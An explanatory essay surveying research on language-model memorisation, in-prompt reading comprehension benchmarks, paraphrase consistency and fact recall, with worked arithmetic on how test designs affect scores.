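Language models can complete some passages word for word without having trained on an exact copy, although people often take a long, exact continuation as proof that a model trained on the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text from the training data and training again. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Given the first 25 tokens of a training document, their 1.6-billion-parameter model could produce the next 25 exactly for about 152,000 documents. They removed every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained new models from scratch. Across model sizes, the new models could still complete as many as 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

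The sequences survived because the training data still contained near-copies that were different enough to escape the filter. Liu and colleagues found such copies for every sequence in a random sample. A much stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. A run of n tokens is called an n-gram, and researchers often use shared n-grams to decide whether a text was in the training data. About 1 percent of the sequences survived this stricter filter, and more of them were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a passage.

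*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on the model OLMo-2-1B and reported that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text tends to exist in many slightly different versions, so when one version is deleted, the model can still learn from the others.

Liu and colleagues also taught models a text without showing it to them intact. They took recent passages, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made as many as 2,000 garbled copies of each by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on the garbled copies, models could often complete the original. In one test, even a model with half a billion parameters could do so when half the tokens in each copy were random.

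It is therefore unclear what "trained on this text" should mean. In his conference slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), Liu imagines a writer who suspects that a developer trained a model on his article. The developer gives him ten trillion tokens of training data. He can search them for his exact words, but the search will miss a paraphrase or a translation.

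Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that Liu's team counted near-copies as unseen text, although the model had in effect seen their content. They argue that recitation is good evidence of memorisation as long as the tester also measures it on similar text that the model can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5 percent of the trained passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one new passage that accounted for the second figure turned out to be in the training data.

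Predictable text is a bigger problem than near-copies for testing whether a model absorbed a document. A model that learned a famous speech from slightly different versions has still learned the speech. But if a model can guess a continuation, completing it is no evidence that the model took in the document. For example, a model could partly guess the end of "The port was closed on 9 May 2022" because the notice has already mentioned 2021 and 2024. This problem is worst for short suffixes.

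### Knowing a text without being able to recite it

A failed recitation test proves even less, because a model can memorise text that it is very unlikely to output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a newer book by the same author that it could not have seen. In the newer book's own prose, the highest probability the model gave any 50-token passage, given the text before it, was about 10⁻²¹. They counted any passage above that probability as memorised. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. A realistic recitation test would therefore miss memorised text amounting to more than half the book.

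That trace is still of the wording, but a model can also learn a text's content without learning its wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) studies the difference using a set of documents invented for the purpose. It distinguishes *verbatim memorisation*, in which the model reproduces a sequence exactly, from *factual memorisation*, in which the model can use a fact from the document in a new setting.

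The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a fact sheet for each, listing the people, places and other details. It then used each sheet to write documents in five styles: news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents and tried to answer them without seeing the text. The tests used only the questions it couldn't answer.

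Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 percent invented documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. At the start, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of almost none of the documents. With enough repetition, the strongest models could do so for all of them. But the models were picking up facts much sooner. Their accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions improved within about 500 training steps and fewer than five passes through the documents.

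Training on the fact sheets alone gave nearly the opposite result. The models soon memorised most of the sheets, but they improved less on the questions than models trained on the full documents. This is surprising because the sheets state the facts most plainly. One likely reason is that the documents describe each event in several wordings, which seems to help models learn facts in a usable form. However, there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the models were trained on each sheet many more times, and the comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

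When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training, accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as it did for the events the models had trained on. The models can't have learned the facts of the omitted events from documents they weren't trained on, but they may have learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, which would help them choose the most plausible of four answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate this kind of learning from learning the facts of an event, and suspect that their invented events overlap more than they intended.

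## Answering questions about a document in the prompt

In a reading test, unlike a recitation test, the model is given the document in the prompt and answers questions about it. Researchers gave machines such tests before chatbots were built on large language models, and the tests had problems early on.

### SQuAD and the distracting sentence

In 2016, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford published SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a stretch of words in the passage, so a program can grade the answers by requiring an exact match or by giving partial credit for shared words. People scored 82.3 percent on exact matches. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher in January 2018, and some news outlets announced that computers could now read better than people.

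Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) that systems often failed when a passage included one added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage identified him as John Elway. The added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A system that had answered correctly then chose Jeff Dean. Across 16 published systems, the average partial-credit score fell from 75 to 36 percent. The systems relied heavily on matching the question's words to the passage's words.

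SQuAD 2.0 added questions in 2018 that the passage doesn't answer, and systems passed the human score on that version too within about a year. Questions about a single Wikipedia paragraph are now too easy to separate the leading models, so researchers use longer documents and harder questions. Distracting text in a long document can still mislead a model. Wikipedia was also an awkward choice because practically every large language model has trained on it.

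### Subtracting what the model already knew

A model that knows a famous treaty from its training can say when the parties signed it without reading the article in the prompt. The simplest correction is to ask every question twice, once open-book and once closed-book. If O is the open-book accuracy and C the closed-book accuracy, then

gain = O − C

share of the remaining questions answered = (O − C) / (1 − C)

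A model that scores 60 percent without the document and 85 percent with it has gained 25 points, which is 62.5 percent of the 40 points it missed without the document. This percentage is better than the raw gain for comparing models. A less knowledgeable model might score 20 percent without the document and 70 percent with it. Its gain of 50 points is twice as large, but it is also 62.5 percent of the 80 points that model missed without the document. The two models made equally good use of the document on the questions they needed it for.

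This arithmetic assumes that the document never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If, in a set of 100 questions, a distracting passage makes the first model lose 5 of the 60 answers it already knew, the model must gain 30 of the other 40, or 75 percent, to reach 85. A tester can see this only by comparing the answers question by question. Guessing also affects the result, because a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

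A model that fails a closed-book question may still have stored the answer in training, and may recall it only with help from the document or a different wording of the question. The tester would then credit the model with reading something it had partly remembered. One way to avoid this is to edit the document. If the article in the prompt gives the treaty a false date and the model repeats that date when asked what the article says, it must have used the article.

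### Documents the model has not seen

Another way to deal with the problem is to use documents that the model can't have learned from. For *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), paid writers invented nearly 18,000 documents of about 1,000 words each, on subjects from company policies to regional folklore. One is a news article about a ransomware attack on a fictional Greenfield University. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the text, and a model gets credit for saying so.

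Every model that Monteiro and colleagues tested on both sets of questions did better on TriviaQA, an older set about Wikipedia articles, than on the questions about the invented documents. They suggest that models may rely on memory more than on reading. That is plausible, but the two sets could also differ in difficulty. Testing the models on both sets without the documents would show how much of the gap came from memory.

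Invented documents also become less useful as tests once models may have trained on them. The team held back most of the collection and released it in stages, with the last part due in June 2025, so that developers could not train on all of it at once. They treated the first part as possibly leaked as soon as they had sent it to commercial models for testing. A model trained today may have seen the whole collection. Even a new document still needs the closed-book check, because models can learn what invented events tend to be like and guess accordingly, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results on omitted events suggested.

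Testers can instead alter a familiar document or use one that is newer than the model's training data. Altering a document works poorly if the changes are superficial. ∞Bench, a collection of long-document tests, uses well-known novels with the main names swapped. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, given excerpts from these altered novels, recognised the originals and identified the changed names. The paper's own test uses new novels.

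### Two claims about the same novel

The test, called NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 works of fiction, 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. People who had read the books wrote most of the claims. NoCha's website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. A reader who knows that the "key" is really the cure for a poison will see why she fails.

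The model receives the whole book, 127,000 tokens on average, and judges one claim at a time. Each pair has one true and one false claim, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that always answers "true" would judge half of the claims correctly but score zero, and random guessing would score 25 percent. Several models favoured one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, recognised 83.5 percent of the false claims but only 55.3 percent of the true ones.

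GPT-4o did best, judging 55.8 percent of pairs correctly, and no open-weight model did better than chance. Human readers agreed with the intended answer on 97.4 percent of the 152 claims they checked. Because the human figure counts single claims, the comparable figure for GPT-4o is its accuracy on single claims, which was about 77 percent, some 20 points lower.

Claims that depended on more of the book were harder. On a subset that readers had sorted by the evidence needed, the commercial models judged 59.8 percent of pairs correctly when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 percent when a longer passage was needed, and 41.6 percent when the whole book was. Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy. Karpinska and colleagues asked the same questions about short stories with either one story or the full collection in the prompt, and Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the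 full collection. The models also did worse on fantasy and science fiction (38.8 percent) than on historical novels (56.4 percent), perhaps because a reader of speculative fiction has to learn from the book how its world works. However, the speculative books were longer on average, and their claims may have been harder in other ways.

The models sometimes gave correct verdicts without reading the book correctly. They had to explain each answer, and three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read. When GPT-4o gave the right verdict, its explanation contained a mistake 21.7 percent of the time. In one case, it correctly rejected a claim about a crime novel but supported its verdict with a quotation that does not appear in the book.

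These scores are from 2024, and the closest recent result in this format is on scientific claims instead of novels. In *SciTrue* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 69.9 percent of pairs correctly, and the best combination of models reached 73.0 percent. The score rose to 93.5 percent when the software could assume that each pair contained one true and one false claim. That assumption makes the task much easier, because the software only has to pick the more plausible claim, and a guess is right half the time. An early run had shown 99.4 percent, because the software used a hidden field linking the two claims and filled in an answer whenever a request to the model failed. Paired claims are a strict test only if the system judging one claim has no information about the other.

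### From finding a sentence to following a story

NoCha's claims are hard to judge for many reasons at once. Artificial tests separate some of these reasons by controlling what a long document contains and what a model must do with it.

In 2023, Greg Kamradt introduced the "needle in a haystack" test. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers, then repeats the test with different text lengths and needle positions. Models soon did very well. In results that Karpinska and colleagues quote, GPT-4 Turbo found every needle in texts of 128,000 tokens, but it got only 40.2 percent of NoCha's pairs right. Command R found 98 percent of the needles and did worse than chance on NoCha.

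A harder version hides two sentences and asks a question that needs both. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, using texts made of tens of thousands of unrelated facts and requiring the model to cite the lines it used. In texts of 10,000 characters, every frontier model they tested both gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98 percent of the time. A test at that length is about as easy for current models as SQuAD and is useful mainly as a baseline for longer texts.

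**Finding the needle without shared words.** In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching words, much as the systems in Jia and Liang's study did. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One needle says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there and use that fact to connect the question to the needle among thousands of words of other text.

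This requires knowledge from outside the document, but the closed-book problem doesn't arise, because the model couldn't have learned about this Yuki from its training data. The question tests whether a model can use what it knows to recognise the relevant sentence, which is part of building a situation model in Kintsch's sense.

GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent on short texts and 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised context window. At that length, most of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4.1, a later model, scored 64.7 percent at 128,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, which is much less able to pick out one sentence from many when it shares no words with the question. Performance dropped further when they added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word. Jia and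 Liang had found eight years earlier that one misleading sentence could lower performance, though it now did so only among thousands of other sentences.

Newer models do much better. Banerjee and colleagues reused two groups of the NoLiMa needles in texts of up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). In one needle, Stuart has been vegan for years, and the model must identify who can't eat brandade, a fish dish. GPT-5 scored between 87.5 and 100 percent in one set of these tests. The comparison with the 2025 results is loose because the new tests used only some of the original needles, but a model whose scores fell the way GPT-4o's did would not have done so well.

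Requiring line numbers also exposed failures that the answers alone would not show. A model that names Stuart but cites the wrong line has guessed or misread. When the text contained two relevant sentences, models often cited the evidence incompletely. When Banerjee and colleagues added sentences that contradicted common knowledge, the gap widened between how often models answered correctly and how often they also cited the right evidence. Evidently, a model can give the answer that a document supports without being able to identify the supporting text, particularly when the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

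**Tracking what the text never states.** In the tests described so far, a sentence in the document contains all or most of the answer. *Context Is Not Comprehension* (Alex Pan and Mary-Anne Williams, 2025) introduces Verbose ListOps, a test designed so that no sentence does. Each problem starts as a ListOps problem, a set of nested operations on short lists of numbers, such as "take the larger of 3 and the smaller of 8 and 5". A program then turns it into a long story that doesn't state the intermediate results.

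In a very short story of this kind, a merchant might receive offers of 8 and 5 coins for a lamp and write down the lower one. After a storm and a long argument with her brother, she compares the number she wrote down with an older offer of 3 and accepts the higher, which is 5. The reader isn't told which number she wrote down, and so has to work it out, remember it through the argument and use it in the comparison.

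Leading models of 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the bare arithmetic easily, but their performance collapsed when the same problems were written as stories of about 10,000 tokens. The difficulty came from having to recognise the operations in ordinary prose and keep track of the results among distractions that looked relevant, since the models could already do the arithmetic and 10,000 tokens is a small fraction of their context windows. Some of the failures might come from flaws in the generated stories, because a sentence that describes an operation unclearly would mislead a careful human too.

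OOLONG, a newer test with a similar demand, asks about totals and patterns across a whole text, so no single passage contains the answer. *LCM* (2026) reports scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long. With only the text in its prompt, the model averaged about 46 and fell below 20 at the longest lengths. It averaged 70.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets it use software tools on the text, and 74.8 with another agent, Volt. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the comparison still shows how much an agent can help. At a million tokens, Claude Code added 47 points without any change to the model's weights.

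It would be odd to disqualify the higher score, since people also take notes and count things on paper when a document is too long to keep in mind. The higher score is a better guide to whether a user can rely on the whole system, while the lower one measures what the model can get from reading the text in a single pass.

Real documents contain difficulties that artificial stories leave out, such as irony and people talking past each other. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests six abilities on long online discussion threads. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 and GPT-5 averaged 58.3. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised these scores to 66.7 and 60.8, but GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, scored about the same with the instruction (39.0) as without it (39.2). Writing out intermediate steps lets a model record results that the text doesn't state, but the steps have to be correct.

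### Why a test needs passages with nothing wrong

Many people use language models to look for mistakes in documents, such as clauses that contradict each other. If every document in a test contained a mistake, a model that always reported one would get full marks for detection. The lighthouse question about Orsel has the same weakness.

*SpecRead* (Huang and Liu, 2026) tests whether models understand the technical specifications that engineers use to design computer chips. Earlier tests had models write hardware code from a specification, so a failure could mean either that the model had misread the specification or that it was bad at writing code. SpecRead instead asks 383 questions about ten components of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, which the model can answer without writing code.

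In 171 of these questions, a script has planted a contradiction in a real excerpt by changing a number, reversing a rule, making two parts conflict or deleting a condition. Another 41 excerpts are unaltered and contain details that look suspicious but are consistent. The model has to give the contradiction's location and type, or answer that there is none. A second set of questions pairs a specification with code that either follows or breaks it.

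Huang and Liu ran the full test on only one small open model, Ministral-3B (about 3 billion parameters), so the results don't show how a frontier model would do.

| What the model read | How often it reported a fault |
|---|---|
| Specifications with a planted contradiction | 171 of 171 |
| Sound specifications | 21 of 41 |
| Code that broke the specification | 95 of 96 |
| Code that followed the specification | 41 of 41 |

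The model reported a contradiction in every contradictory specification, but also in 51.2 percent of the sound ones, so an engineer would have to check about half of the sound specifications as well. It pointed to the right place in 78.9 percent of the contradictory specifications by a loose standard, which requires its citation to share at least a quarter of the distinctive words in the correct location. By the stricter standard that Huang and Liu use for their main result, it did so in 48.0 percent.

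On code, the model's yes-or-no answers were useless because it reported a fault almost every time. Even after the researchers told it that the code might be fully compliant, it objected to all 41 correct pieces. It sometimes found the altered code, though, so the locations it cited were more informative than its yes-or-no answers.

A model can find an altered number in a document without understanding what is wrong with it. In one specification for an encryption component, the script had changed the number of processing rounds so that it conflicted with the number of clock cycles given elsewhere. The model quoted the altered number but cited an unrelated sentence about speed as the conflict.

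Huang and Liu also ran the closed-book check. On 20 questions that asked for a fact or required combining several sections, the model got 10 right with the excerpt and 3 without it. They attributed two of those three correct answers to questions that gave away too much and the third to a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. By the formula above, the excerpt let the model answer 7 of the remaining 17 questions, or 41 percent, although 20 questions is too few for a precise estimate.

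Larger models also raise false alarms, at very different rates. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on spotting bad citations, again mixed with sound ones. The table shows four of these configurations.

| Model | Easy cases caught | Hard cases caught | Sound citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
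| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

The last column shows that GPT-4o objected to half of the sound citations, so its objection to any particular citation is weak evidence of a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 missed nearly half of the hard cases but rarely objected to a sound citation. Without that column, GPT-4o would look almost as good as the two models above it, and Claude Opus 4.6 would look like the worst of the four.

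## Rewording and reversing questions about stored facts

In a closed-book test, a model that has stored what the Orsel notice says should do equally well on the direct and reworded questions about Mira Dahl's predecessor, while one that has stored little more than the notice's wording may answer only the direct question.

The test depends on the two questions meaning the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two texts that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. Shared words are a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases with no words in common, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

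### Drops in accuracy and changes of answer

Researchers measure the effect of rewording in two ways. The simpler measure is the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the reworded ones. The other is consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A question with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a model answers "Tomas Reyk" to three wordings of a question and "Mira Dahl" to a fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so its consistency is 50 percent.

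The consistency measure comes from ParaRel, a test introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model fills the blank in "Homeland originally aired on ___" and in "Homeland premiered on ___", choosing from a list of possible answers. BERT-large, an early language model, gave the same answer for 61.1 percent of such pairs. It got 65.7 percent of the facts right under at least one wording, but only 29.5 percent under every wording.

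Consistent answers can still be wrong. As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues included a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was perfectly consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate.

More recent studies have mostly measured how much accuracy drops when questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a collection of school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options left unchanged. On the easier set, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90 to 84 percent and Mistral's from 84 to 74 percent. On the harder set, each model's accuracy fell by 6 or 7 percentage points.

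In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in two ways. One version paraphrased the question. The other also replaced the names of the main people or things with descriptions based on a related property or event. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions.

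Reddy M and Karmakar interpret these drops as a sign that the models had memorised the questions. But an indirect reference also adds a step to the task. "Who ran the port of Orsel before the person in charge on 9 May 2022?" has the same answer as the direct question about Reyk, but the model first has to work out that the person in charge was Dahl. It could fail at that step even if it had stored the fact about Reyk.

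### When the rewording is at fault

A drop can also come from bad paraphrases. A model whose answers don't depend on wording at all might get 90 percent of the original questions right. If 7 percent of the rewritten questions have lost a detail or changed their meaning, so that the expected answer no longer fits, the model's score will fall to about 84 percent. That fall is as large as Qwen's drop on the easier ARC questions.

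Navarro Carranza acknowledges that some of the rewritten questions had added or lost information. The automatic checks could not catch this, because they only required a rewrite to be non-empty, different from the original and not too short. Reddy M and Karmakar describe no check on the rewrites, and two of their results are odd. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals, so its rewrites may have made some questions clearer or given away part of the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29.2 percent of the originals right, when guessing would give about 25 percent, so a fault in collecting its answers seems more likely than a lack of knowledge.

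Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their rewordings more carefully. They discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original, since these hardly test anything. One language model then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a second checked that the two logically implied each other. People also compared about 1,250 pairs and judged the questions equivalent in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

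With these controls, the accuracy of 13 models usually changed by no more than 5 points, but individual answers were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues graded answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For some models, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings in more than a fifth of questions. Accuracy stays the same when such changes cancel out, for example when a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

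Some of these changes don't involve a fact that the model sometimes gets right. On one set of obscure questions, GPT-3.5 answered only 9.1 percent correctly in their original form and 6.8 percent by majority vote across wordings, but its grade changed on 21.8 percent. At least a quarter of those changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47 percent of questions got conflicting grades under different wordings. This figure is more sensitive to bad paraphrases than the comparison with the most common grade, because a single bad paraphrase is enough to create a conflict but rarely changes which grade is most common. If each question has five rewordings and 5 percent of all rewordings are faulty, about 23 percent of questions will have at least one faulty version.

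Other checks are weaker. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models averaged 54 percent on both the first and the last paraphrase of each question, and treats this as evidence of the paraphrases' quality, but two equally faulty sets would give the same result. More usefully, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that rewordings that made a small model fail had much the same length and grammatical complexity as those that didn't, so longer or more convoluted questions alone don't explain the failures.

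When the questions are about a document, the tester can also ask every reworded question open-book. If a competent reader can't answer a question even with the Orsel notice to consult, the question is probably flawed.

### Stored facts that the model cannot recall

A wrong closed-book answer to a sound question can mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test called WikiProfile to distinguish the two. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

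One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten tasks test *encoding*, which is whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the earlier part of the passage and then a question whose answer is the name.

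Four closed-book questions test whether the model can recall the fact. Two are direct questions whose answer is Paterson, and two are reversed questions whose answer is Love and Money. In each direction, one question follows Wikipedia's wording closely and the other is closer to what a user would type. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Calderon and colleagues had each of 13 models answer every question eight times. The grade g(q) is the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out the few answers that were too vague to mark as right or wrong. They then define the two terms as follows:

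- a model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks
- a model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four closed-book questions

A fact counts as encoded after one success because any success suggests that the model has stored it. Knowing requires four successes because someone who knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is worded. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with thinking switched off so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowing both with and without thinking, which gives five possible profiles for a fact.

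| Profile | Meaning | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
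| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but could not recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Models trained to think could recall 40 to 65 percent of such facts when they did so. Smaller models more often failed to encode facts in the first place. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters did not encode 85 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion.

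These facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training and which many other websites copy. A model may encode a company handbook much less reliably if it appeared only once in the training data.

**Rare facts.** Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recalling them rather than storing them.

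GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and reversed questions for 74 percent. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Other researchers have produced a larger drop in accuracy on reversed questions, known as the "reversal curse", by training models on invented facts.

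Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can start from the band's name, recall that Paterson formed it, and pick the right option using only the direction it learned. The result suggests that the fact is in the weights, but not that the model can get from Paterson to the band.

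### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

By design, knowing is a much harder test to pass than encoding. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that has a 90 percent chance of passing any question or task about any fact, independently of the others. Then

share encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

share known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The imaginary model has a gap of 33 points, about the same as GPT-5's, even though it is no worse at answering questions than at completing passages. So the definitions could, in principle, create the entire gap.

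Some of the paper's results are evidence against this. Random slips in single answers can't be the cause, because a model passes a question by getting more than half of the eight answers right. If each answer had a 90 percent chance of being correct, the model would pass a question 99.5 percent of the time and all four questions about 98 percent of the time. A gap like GPT-5's requires questions that the model gets wrong most of the time. Calderon and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other thresholds up to 0.99, and their main conclusions held.

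Every real model failed reversed questions more often than direct ones, whether Calderon and colleagues counted all facts or only encoded ones. The imaginary model would fail both equally often. The definitions can't explain this difference, because a model has to pass two out of two questions in either direction.

Thinking gives further evidence that real models differ from the imaginary one. It recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but could not directly recall, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. In the imaginary model, a fact would count as not encoded only because of bad luck on two tasks, so thinking should recover both kinds of fact equally often.

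Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the wording close to Wikipedia with the everyday wording and found no significant difference. But these tests compared overall success rates, and Faghih and colleagues found that such rates can stay level while many individual answers change. The models may still have lost credit for some facts only because they had to pass under both wordings.

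The published figures for GPT-5 give a rough estimate of how much each kind of question adds to the gap between encoding and knowing. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, or about 79 percent of all facts. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to 16. If the test included only one direct question, the gap would be between 8 and 16 points, depending on how often GPT-5 failed both wordings for the same fact.

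So about half the gap comes from requiring reversed answers. That half still reflects a real failure, because a person who knows that Dahl succeeded Reyk can normally also say who succeeded Reyk. But the rate at which a model fails ordinary questions about facts it has stored is probably much lower than a third.

The finding about rare facts depends more on the definitions. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rate was 84.6 percent for popular facts and 63.3 percent for rare ones. If the four questions were independent, these rates would correspond to passing a single question 96 and 89 percent of the time. That 7-point difference is close to the 5-point difference in encoding. The questions are surely not independent, so the true difference is probably larger, but comparing scores on single questions would be fairer.

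### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Surprisingly, thinking helps here, even though naming a band's bassist requires no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently correct, rather than just giving more varied answers that occasionally included a right one. Gemma models that were merely told to reason step by step did show something like this second effect. They more often got at least one of eight answers right, but were less often right nearly every time.

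Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the length of the original thinking. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation itself must have helped. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and no amount of it raised accuracy as much as real thinking did.

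The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts. With thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off again and supplied the facts from that list, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model still answered correctly, but it failed when they instead supplied meaningless text of similar length.

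This kind of recall can also fail when the model invents the related facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared different attempts at the same question.

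*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models by default do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve this reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve recall without having the model reason first. The training made the model usually give correct answers that it had rarely given before, but did not teach it new facts. It works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally.

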